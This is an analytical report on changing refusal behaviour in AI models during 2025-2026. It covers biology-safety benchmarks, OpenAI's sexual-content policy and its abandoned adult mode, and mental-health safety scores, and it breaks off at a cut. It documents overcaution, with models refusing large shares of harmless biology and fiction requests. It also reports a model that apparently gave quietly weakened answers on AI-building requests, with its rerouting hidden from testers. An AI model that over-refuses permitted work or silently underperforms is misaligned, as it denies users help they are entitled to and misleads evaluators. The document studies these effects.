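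BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so a model could tell them apart partly by style. RefusalBench removes most of that clue by writing each task in three versions that differ only in the target protein. Weidener and colleagues label these benign, borderline and dual-use, in order of increasing risk. In May 2026 they ran all 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models, including three successive Claude Opus models, which can therefore be compared on identical prompts.

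| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign versions refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline versions refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use versions refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J (dual-use minus benign) | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Opus 4.5 refused every dual-use prompt and about a third of the benign ones, so its J is 1.000 − 0.329 = 0.671. Opus 4.7 also refused every dual-use prompt, but its refusal rate on benign prompts more than doubled, so its J is 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, mostly because Opus 4.7 refused more of the benign prompts.

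Across 703 matched attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 112 that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered one that Opus 4.6 had refused, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Twenty-three prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none went the other way. Of those 23, 21 were benign, and most were requests for new proteins that would bind to or otherwise act on human proteins, which is routine work in drug discovery.

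Even when the target was harmless, refusal rates depended on the kind of task. Weidener and colleagues found that the four Claude models they tested, taken together, refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. They think the safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the output, though they can't rule out that certain keywords trigger the refusals.

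Anthropic partly reversed this in its next release, Opus 4.8. On the Weidener and colleagues leaderboard, that model refused 57% of benign prompts and still refused every dual-use one, for a J of 0.43. Two of the three grading models had changed by then, so the comparison is slightly imprecise. But in BioTIER, where a different team used different prompts, Opus 4.7 also refused clearly more harmless prompts than either Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

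RefusalBench and BioTIER give conflicting results for some models. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but no more than about 2% of BioTIER's harmless ones. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, refused 91.5% of the benign protein-design prompts, yet it answered most of BioTIER's hazardous questions. Perhaps the format of a protein-design task triggers refusals that a plain question doesn't, or the two teams reached the model through services with different filters. A model's over-refusal rate on one test is therefore not a reliable guide to how it treats biology in general.

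J also depends on which hazardous prompts are used. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17.0% of the dual-use versions, so it barely distinguished them from the benign versions (J = 0.132). That low refusal rate overstates how much help it gave, because 64.3% of its answers to the dual-use versions were partial and left out something substantial. When Weidener and colleagues replaced the dual-use versions with their 15 plainly harmful prompts, the model refused 96% and its J rose to 0.922. The leaderboard ranks models by J on the plainly harmful prompts, so its values differ from the main ones in the paper, except for models like Claude that refuse everything in both hazardous sets.

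Most of Claude's refusals in RefusalBench probably came from software around the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals cited safety policy, in what looked like a few standard templates, so they describe their result as a property of Anthropic's whole service. If they are right, the jump in refusals from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 may be due more to a change in the classifier than to a change in the model.

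### Changes after release

A ranking of models by refusal rate can quickly go out of date. In May, GPT-5.5 refused hazardous prompts 22 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in the repeat runs in July 2026, Gemini refused them 21 points more often than GPT-5.5. Gemini's refusal rate had risen by 28 points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12.

These swings are too large to be random variation, since Claude Opus 4.8's score moved by 0.1 points between its two runs. Marshall and colleagues also found that each model's changes went mostly in one direction and were spread over many topics. This looks more like a developer adjusting the sensitivity of a general filter than fixing a gap on a particular subject.

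Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July were system-level blocks, but the underlying model may still have been refusing too. When a classifier blocks a request first, the model can't refuse it, so the blocks probably replaced most of Gemini's earlier refusals and added new ones. The share of refusals that were blocks also changed for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20.

Gemini's refusals therefore rose the second time for a different reason than the first. Between Gemini 2.5 and the May test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's models themselves began to refuse more. Between May and July, Google appears to have put a new or stricter classifier in front of the same model. The classifier hardly affected harmless questions, so stricter biology safeguards don't have to block a lot of ordinary science.

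### Claude Fable 5 and schoolbook biology

By contrast, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the technology site The Verge asked the model some basic questions and got many refusals. IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese account of the test, reports that Fable 5 would not explain hay fever, describe a cell membrane, or say what mitochondria do or how asthma drugs work. It sometimes answered "what is DNA?", and when it refused, Claude Opus 4.8 usually took over and gave a full answer.

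Anthropic had conceded at launch that its deliberately broad safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It later wrote that the alternative to blocking almost all biology queries was to delay the model for weeks or months while refining the classifier, which would have kept the model from everyone who wanted it for other work.

Fable 5 also flagged requests from some of those other users. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking it to help translate a widely used program for measuring gene activity into a different programming language. The task was software engineering, and Patro had done similar rewrites with earlier Claude models. Fable 5 flagged the request at once and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8.

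Users could see when their biology requests were redirected from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with a separate restriction, under which Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI. However, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a log rather than in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so testers who read only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

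On 7 August Anthropic loosened the filter, having rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, spelled out the harmless uses in detail, and retrained it (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the older model than with the launch version. The figure includes both justified and needless diversions, so it does not measure over-refusal, but a cut that large in diversions of ordinary users' requests must have come mainly from harmless questions.

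The new rules chiefly helped patients, students and clinicians, though Fable 5 still had a reputation for refusing some everyday questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quoted one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Fable 5 also still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company offers vetted life scientists looser safeguards on some of its models through a verification programme.

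The launch restrictions and the August update both worked through Anthropic's classifiers, which controlled whether the model was allowed to answer. The model itself stayed the same and could explain mitochondria all along.

### Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7

The next change came with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. In September, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compared several models on one question about a laboratory method. The method uses a soap-like substance to break open human cells in a patient's sample, which makes the DNA of any microbes easier to find. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four Chinese models with downloadable weights answered well. The comparison used only one prompt, but the later BioTIER results suggest that its outcome was typical.

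By then SecureBio was running BioTIER regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, with almost no change on the hazardous ones. Over roughly the same period, the share of hazardous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to system-level blocks. Most other models' results held steady.

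BioTIER's scores give these approximate values of J.

| Model and date (2026) | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | 95% | 11–14% | 0.81–0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | 99% | 63% | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | 99% | 43% | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 1–3% | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.7, early November | 80% | 1–3% | 0.78 |

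Opus 5.5 refused more hazardous prompts than any other model here, but was the worst at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Given 100 hazardous and 100 harmless BioTIER prompts, Opus 4.8 would answer about five of the hazardous ones and refuse about 12 of the harmless ones. In late October, Opus 5.5 would have answered one and refused 63. The stricter setting therefore prevented four harmful answers but added about 51 needless refusals, so it was justified only if a harmful answer was at least 13 times as bad as a needless refusal. After the November change, that threshold was about eight times.

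A threshold of 13 is low for help with a biological weapon. But if there were 1,000 harmless questions for each hazardous one, the threshold would be about 13,000, or less if the harmless ones were everyday questions.

How bad a harmful answer is depends on whether it would help anyone, which is hard to measure. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in laboratory tasks relevant to virology, but many participants in both groups failed to finish, which made a difference hard to detect. Anthropic judged in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. If that's right, the danger rose a good deal within about a year, and a trial of the older models is weak evidence of whether the newer safeguards are too strict.

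SecureBio's data also show Claude's refusals of hazardous and harmless prompts changing separately, after moving together in earlier releases. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Claude refused slightly more hazardous prompts and many more harmless ones. In the week to 5 November, Anthropic brought the share of harmless prompts answered back up by about 19 percentage points, with almost no drop in refusals of hazardous ones. Anthropic says it has continued to reduce needless blocks since Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 had little to gain from refusing less, because it already answered nearly every harmless prompt. Its refusals of hazardous prompts fell by about eight percentage points, while its answers to harmless ones rose slightly.

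### Chemistry

There is only weak evidence that refusals rose equally for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and some evidence suggests they did not. This is so even though developers' policies usually group the two together and Fable 5's classifiers covered both from the start.

Fable 5 was much more willing to answer The Verge's few chemistry questions. According to IT之家, it briefly described TNT without saying how to make it, and it discussed chlorine's use as a chemical weapon. A general question about the nerve agent sarin went to Opus 4.8. Both models refused a request for instructions on producing anthrax, a biological agent, and the conversation ended.

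Those results fit poorly with Anthropic's statement that most requests in biology and chemistry would go to the older model. Perhaps the chemistry classifier was narrower in practice than the announcement implied, or The Verge chose mild questions. The Verge asked too few questions to tell which, but the results suggest that Fable 5 blocked chemistry questions only when they concerned particular weapons, while it blocked nearly all questions about biology.

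The August update doesn't help much, because Anthropic's 85% figure covers only biology. Toxicology and molecular design, which both overlap with chemistry, remained restricted. A chemist who designs drug molecules might therefore have noticed no improvement, but Anthropic gave no separate figure for chemistry.

BioTIER covers toxins, including small-molecule ones, but doesn't test chemical weapons more broadly. Marshall and colleagues mention chemistry only as a field to which their tiers might extend. They also describe two related projects that cover chemical risks. Researchers at the RAND Corporation measured how much models know about biology and chemistry, but not what they refuse. The FORTRESS test pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts, but its harmful requests are adversarial, so it measures resistance to attack more than how models handle direct requests.

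The most relevant refusal figures concern drugs rather than chemical weapons, and they come from models that are now several generations out of date. Weidener and colleagues cite Noever and McKee's *Forbidden Science* benchmark, which tested four models on questions about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while Mistral's model tried to answer all of them. This gap resembles the one between the two companies on biology, and it suggests that Anthropic was cautious about dangerous science well before Fable 5. Measuring a trend would require running a set of chemistry prompts like BioTIER's, with both harmless and hazardous questions, on old and new models.

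## Have models become more willing to write sexual content and fiction?

OpenAI relaxed its written rules on erotica and gore in February 2025. It later promised a much bigger change, a ChatGPT mode that would write erotica for adults, but shelved it five months after the promise. There is far less evidence about what the models write, so conclusions about their behaviour are only tentative, while those about the rules are fairly firm. SecureBio put the same biology questions to old and new models, but the evidence on erotica and dark fiction comes mostly from policy documents, news reports, users' complaints and OpenAI's own scores.

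### Which rules changed

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, has different rules for four kinds of request involving sexual content or fiction. The table summarises the rules in the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025.

| Kind of content | May a model produce it? | Relaxed in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Erotica about consenting adults | Only in a suitable context, such as art, science, history or news | Yes |
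| Violent or dark fiction | Yes, but extreme gore only in the same contexts as erotica | Yes, for gore |
| Sexual content involving minors | Never, even in fiction | No |
| Sexual images of real people | No deepfakes or revenge porn | No |

The Spec's strictest rule bans sexual content involving minors. A model must refuse even to translate such content when the user supplies it. If someone asks for a story about a schoolchild having sex with a teacher, the model should decline and may offer a story about the consequences that contains no sexual detail. It may still discuss abuse in a factual, non-graphic way, for instance in sex education. OpenAI has kept adding measures against child sexual abuse material, including a detection tool released in November 2026 and described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

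OpenAI places erotica and gore in a milder class that it calls "sensitive" content. A model may translate, summarise or correct this material if the user provides it. A novelist could therefore ask ChatGPT to fix the grammar in an explicit chapter that it would have declined to write.

Limits on violent fiction depend more on practical detail than on subject matter. OpenAI makes no artistic exception for dangerous instructions, so a crime writer can get a gruesome poisoning scene but not a working recipe for the poison.

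When OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024, it wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow explicit material "in age-appropriate contexts", as Slashdot noted. The February 2025 version permitted erotica and gore in some contexts, including "creative" ones. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* describes the earlier position as a ban on all sexual content. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), presented the update as a commitment to "intellectual freedom" and did not mention erotica.

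The relaxation was smaller than it sounds. By October 2025 OpenAI had replaced "creative" with "artistic", and one of its examples suggests a narrow reading of either word. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, which is creative writing in any ordinary sense, OpenAI's approved answer is a suggestive story that leaves out the explicit details. OpenAI seems to mean works in which the sex serves some larger purpose, but it gives no test for distinguishing these from plain erotica. Reasonable graders could disagree about many requests, and two versions of a model could easily handle them differently.

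OpenAI also counts some refusals as mistakes. For example, a model breaks OpenAI's rules if it refuses to answer a factual question about what happens during intercourse on the grounds that it can't write "erotic content."

### The adult mode that never arrived

In October 2025, Altman promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, according to heise's *Adult Mode*. This would have gone well beyond the artistic exception. OpenAI had recently made ChatGPT stricter after reports of unhealthy attachments to chatbots and a lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide. Altman argued that the stricter rules had made it less useful and enjoyable for people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI could now relax the restrictions in most cases because it had new tools for dealing with serious distress.

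When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Two months earlier, he had said he was proud that the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. One of the critics, the businessman Mark Cuban, doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and thought nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots might be.

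OpenAI missed the December date. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters that adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*). OpenAI then postponed it again to work on higher priorities (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*).

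Meanwhile, OpenAI had narrowed the plan. Adult mode would write explicit text but would not produce explicit images, audio or video, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. An OpenAI spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography. The restriction would have kept adult mode from producing sexual images of real people, but it did not address the other objections.

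Several of those objections came from OpenAI's own council on wellbeing and AI, made up of eight researchers and experts. The council unanimously warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access it. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

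The warning about minors was supported by the error rate of OpenAI's age prediction, which at one point classified about 12% of underage users as adults. Around 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so that rate would have given about 12 million of them access to adult mode, though not all would have used it. (The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general, which may be a looser description of the same test.) OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

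OpenAI could have demanded stronger evidence of adulthood, but then it would have misclassified more adults as minors. Suppose it had 800 million adult users and could halve the share of teenagers misclassified as adults by misclassifying another 2% of adults as minors. Six million fewer teenagers would get into adult mode, but 16 million more adults would get the teenagers' version of ChatGPT. Identity checks, which the phrase "verified adults" suggested, would have avoided much of this problem, but OpenAI relied mainly on predicting users' ages.

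The warning about dependence is harder to assess. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a September 2025 survey by Vantage Point Counseling Services, in which nearly a third of 1,012 US adults said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with an AI chatbot. That seems high, but if it is even roughly right, many people were already forming such attachments without erotica from ChatGPT, so withholding it is not enough to prevent them. Erotica could still make the attachments stronger or more common. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects before deciding whether to release the feature.

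Delivering adult mode also required more than a rule change, because OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. Its engineers found it harder than they had expected to make the models write it reliably. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

OpenAI shelved its plans for a ChatGPT adult mode in March 2026. heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, based on a Financial Times report, attributes the decision mainly to criticism from investors and resistance inside the company.

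Adult mode doesn't appear to have launched by December 2026. On 6 September, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to the Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). This fits OpenAI's statement in August that it used an extra safeguard to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. There is no sign of a later launch, though OpenAI could have made ChatGPT somewhat more permissive without announcing it.

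### The other developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, didn't wait. By October 2025 it already offered erotica through an anime companion and a "spicy" video generator, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* (2025). Its looser approach had a notorious failure with images of real people, including children, whom users undressed with its Grok chatbot, as Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* mentions.

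Anthropic and Google had stricter written rules in 2025. Anthropic's usage policy banned sexually explicit content, including erotic chat. Google's policy banned content made for sexual gratification but allowed for possible exceptions on artistic or educational grounds, so it was closer to OpenAI's Model Spec than to Anthropic's policy. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and xAI had moved towards erotica for adults, but only xAI had released it.

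### What the models wrote

Written rules are an imperfect guide to how models behave. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, June 2025) compared how four models handled prompts ranging from explicitly sexual to educational, with neutral prompts as a control. The study was qualitative, so it describes styles of response, not refusal rates.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused strictly and consistently, in line with Anthropic's policy. GPT-4o tended to redirect the conversation, depending on the context. Gemini 2.5 Flash was permissive up to a threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was the least consistent, and some of its apparent refusals were not actual refusals.

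Gemini's permissiveness is a little surprising given Google's policy, but it may depend on whether people use the app or the developer interface. Lipphardt and colleagues later found signs that the app moderated sexual questions more heavily.

Lai's results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover one model per company at one point in time, so they can't show a trend, and each company has since released newer models. Running the same prompts on those models would show whether the differences between companies have narrowed.

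OpenAI's scores cover several generations of models, but they count only answers that break its policy. The nearly flat score for sexual content therefore doesn't show whether the models wrote more erotica.

Gore failures rose with GPT-5.6, which is a clearer sign of loosening, but the rise looks more like a lapse in training than a decision to let people write darker stories. The gore test also leaves out most violent fiction, such as murder mysteries and war novels with little graphic detail.

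A better test would use a fixed series of requests for fiction, from a kiss to an explicit scene between adults, and record how far each model went. A second series could run from a fist fight to drawn-out torture. Graders would describe what each model wrote without applying any company's current policy. Testers using an app would also record the age it had assigned them.

### Complaints about stricter models

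Users' complaints suggest that models have not become more permissive across the board. Wilkins notes that some users had spent months asking OpenAI for fewer restrictions on erotica. In late 2025, one of them posted in an OpenAI forum thread called *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. This user had asked ChatGPT about the coming adult mode, and it had replied that it would never allow explicit content again.

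That reply is poor evidence of OpenAI's plans, since a model doesn't have reliable information about what its developer will do next. The thread's title does describe a real frustration, though. Anyone who took "creative contexts" to cover their own erotic stories would have expected ChatGPT to write them, while OpenAI's train example called for leaving out the explicit parts. Because the policy was vague, users who read it as permissive may sometimes have thought ChatGPT was violating it when it was following it.

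The complaints about Google's Gemini app describe a more sudden change. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), they followed an app update around 26 August 2026, whose release notes did not mention filters. Users reported that Gemini now blocked fiction and role-play involving blood, injury or anything "over PG", and that a mention of blood sometimes brought up a crisis helpline. One person said the app had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's Google Play rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

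Some users said Gemini's answers broke off partway through. Developers reported the same in AI Studio, Google's tool for building with its models, even when they had set the adjustable safety filters to block nothing. A system-level block on the output would look like this, so Google may have tightened its filters without changing the model. Gemini's biology refusals had also shifted to system-level blocks earlier that summer, but that shift had little effect on harmless questions, while the August complaints are mostly about harmless stories.

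The evidence for the August change is weak. The AI Downside is an unsigned blog devoted to AI's faults, annoyed users are more likely to post than satisfied ones, and a drop in ratings doesn't show which part of an update people disliked. The blog also relies on one user's 26 tests, in which the filters blocked harmless prose but let explicit images through. It gives two different dates for these tests, one of which is the day after the blog post came out. Even so, Google probably tightened something, because many people complained about the same kind of refusal at about the same time, but nobody has measured by how much.

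### Stricter rules for teenagers

The best-documented tightening applies to users under 18. On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Altman had planned to allow erotica for adults that same month.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version of the chatbot, on 18 August 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* that it restricts romantic and sexual conversations, among other things. OpenAI automatically enrols every user it can identify as under 18, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Age prediction was supposed to let OpenAI relax its rules for adults, but so far OpenAI has used it to restrict teenagers.

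Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers also get these restrictions, and may conclude that ChatGPT has become more prudish in general. This could explain some complaints about refused fiction, although OpenAI hasn't published how often the system makes this mistake.

OpenAI built its rules for teenage users into the later stages of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that the rules depend less on outside filters. If the model knows or is told that a user is probably under 18, it should apply tighter limits to sexual content and graphic violence and decline all romantic role-play. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for teenage users, including on sexual content and gore. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The smaller GPT-6 Sol also did better than its predecessor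 in all six.

OpenAI designed these tests to catch answers that are too permissive for teenagers. A higher score is therefore good evidence that the model became stricter, but it doesn't show whether a 16-year-old can still get help with a love or war story for school.

Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children's use of technology, found that the safeguards in the teenage version of ChatGPT didn't work as OpenAI had promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The group found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Its verdict covers the product as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about romance and sex. OpenAI's scores compare one model with another on difficult conversations, so a model can score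 better than its predecessor and still fall short of what parents were promised.

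## How have responses about suicide and self-harm changed?

ChatGPT's answers about suicide and self-harm improved in late 2025, but have since got worse with some releases and better with others. In the same period, it became much better at responding to people who have delusions or are unhealthily attached to it, a larger improvement that has mostly lasted. Nearly all the numbers behind these findings come from OpenAI, which wrote the policy, built the tests and graded the answers, and they cover only OpenAI's own models.

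### Why a refusal is not enough

In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the person at risk is usually the user. In most other harm categories, the user might hurt somebody else, and a refusal at least denies them help doing so. But a flat refusal can leave someone in a crisis feeling rebuffed, or end the only conversation they are having about it. The right answer also depends on what the user said earlier. Asking which medicines are dangerous in overdose is normal for a nurse or the parent of a toddler, but alarming from someone who wrote an hour ago that they saw no reason to go on.

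OpenAI tests its models on four kinds of situation. Some users ask for self-harm instructions, which the model should withhold. Others say they intend to hurt themselves, and the model has to respond with care and point them towards help. Some show signs of psychosis, mania or isolated delusions, and the main danger is that the model agrees with them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the approved reply, the model takes the fear seriously, tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact.

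The last situation is emotional reliance, where a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of their wellbeing, obligations or other relationships. Any single message may look harmless, and the danger may emerge only over weeks.

A model can comply or refuse in the usual sense only when someone asks for instructions. In the other three situations, a score measures how well the model responded, and a refusal could be a bad response.

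### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating the answers of different models or giving advice. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them to train and evaluate the model.

*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that self-harm scores on OpenAI's hard conversations rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for statements of intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for instructions. Scores rose more for mental health (delusions, psychosis and mania), from 0.273 to 0.926, and for emotional reliance, from 0.507 to 0.976.

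OpenAI put asterisks beside the two lowest baselines, 0.273 and 0.507, because it wrote those tests after the older version launched in August and ran them on that version retrospectively. Later models have an advantage on these tests, as they do on OpenAI's other hard tests, so some of the improvement probably comes from how OpenAI chose the conversations.

Sixteen days later, OpenAI published new scores for the same two versions. The table shows the failure rates from both cards.

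| Test | October card: old → updated | November card: old → updated |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% → 7.4% | 74.9% → 5.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% → 2.4% | 31.2% → 1.4% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% → 6.7% | 10.7% → 10.7% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% → 11.0% | 14.2% → 5.7% |

The mental health result barely changed the second time. The old model scored better on emotional reliance than it had before, but the update still showed a very large improvement. For statements of intent, the improvement disappeared. OpenAI did not explain why. The safest reading is that the update clearly helped with delusions, dependence and requests for instructions, but may not have helped with statements of intent.

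*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) also estimates that, in real ChatGPT use, bad answers fell after the update by 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. The self-harm estimate also reflects new safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the model, so that drop isn't due to retraining alone.

Clinicians then compared more than 1,800 answers from the updated model and older models. They judged that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm. These reductions are much smaller than the 90% fall in failures on the automated mental health test. Part of the gap may be due to different baselines, since the clinicians' comparison used GPT-4o and the automated test used the August version of GPT-5. The automated test also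 measured how well the model followed guides that OpenAI had trained it on, while the clinicians were free to disagree with those guides.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another, with two of them reaching the same verdict on an answer only 71–77% of the time. A score of 0.976 therefore means that 97.6% of the answers satisfied OpenAI's policy as its grader applied it, not that 97.6% would satisfy any given psychiatrist.

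OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share, including some of the same users, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, this comes to 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third. The true numbers could be much lower or higher. Such conversations are so rare that even an accurate detector may flag more people who are fine than people who are in trouble.

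### The reasoning models caught up later

The October update covered only the default model. Users could instead pick the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, which still failed more than half of the mental health conversations. OpenAI had begun to reroute sensitive conversations to safer models, which should have protected some of these users.

The next table combines the November card with OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December. GPT-5.1 has the same scores on these two tests in both cards, so combining them is reasonable. The GPT-5 Instant column is for the October version.

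| Failure rate | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant model | 5.6% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| Mental health, reasoning model | 53.4% | 31.6% | 8.5% |
| Emotional reliance, Instant model | 1.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Emotional reliance, reasoning model | 18.8% | 21.5% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.1 Instant's failure rate doubled for mental health and roughly quadrupled for emotional reliance. OpenAI called these slight regressions, which is fair in percentage points, and the model still did far better than the August version of GPT-5.

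Results differed in early trials with real users. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. The reasoning version of GPT-5.1 did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance, with high confidence, although it had done slightly worse on the hard conversations.

GPT-5.2 brought the reasoning model close to the level the default model had reached in October. It also cut the reasoning model's self-harm failures from 6.3% to 3.7%. The Instant version's self-harm failures fell less, from 7.5% to 6.2%.

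In the December card, OpenAI also merged its two self-harm tests into one. In the last separate scores, from November, GPT-5.1 Instant failed 9.1% of the conversations about intent and 5.0% of those about instructions. The combined score doesn't distinguish failures where the model complied with a harmful request by describing a method from those where it responded badly to someone in despair.

### Conversations with a simulated user

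In OpenAI's earlier tests, the grader judged only the final answer in a fixed conversation. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user talks with the model over many turns and reacts to each answer. The grader checks every answer, and the score is the share of answers that break no rule.

This kind of test can reveal when a model's own replies make a conversation worse. Suppose a user says their family would be better off without them, and the model warmly agrees that they must feel like a burden. The user's next message will probably be darker, and the model must then respond to a situation it helped create. A single-prompt test would end before that happened. A fixed transcript can include the darker message, but that message stays the same however well the model would have handled the earlier ones.

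In OpenAI's April 2026 card, these were the failure rates of four reasoning models.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 7.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 9.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| Mental health, simulated user | 24.7% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated user | 14.3% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

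Results in all four rows improve up to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's gain on the fixed self-harm conversations as statistically significant. GPT-5.5 then did worse in every row, but the decline was large only on self-harm, where failures roughly tripled on both tests. OpenAI did not say whether these declines were significant, but chance is a less convincing explanation because failures rose similarly on both self-harm tests.

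Even when a model's failure rate is low, a user is more likely to get a failing answer in a long conversation than from a single question. GPT-5.5 scored 0.937 on self-harm. If each of its answers had an independent 6.3% chance of breaking the policy, ten answers would contain at least one failure 48% of the time (1 − 0.937¹⁰). For GPT-5.4, the figure would be 21%. Both figures are probably too high for real use, because failures are likely to cluster in a few conversations and OpenAI designs its simulated users to be difficult.

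In OpenAI's October 2025 system card, the mental health and emotional reliance tests had the highest failure rates of any category. By April 2026 few failures remained on those tests, at least with these simulated users, and self-harm had become the weakest of the three areas.

### The quick models on self-harm

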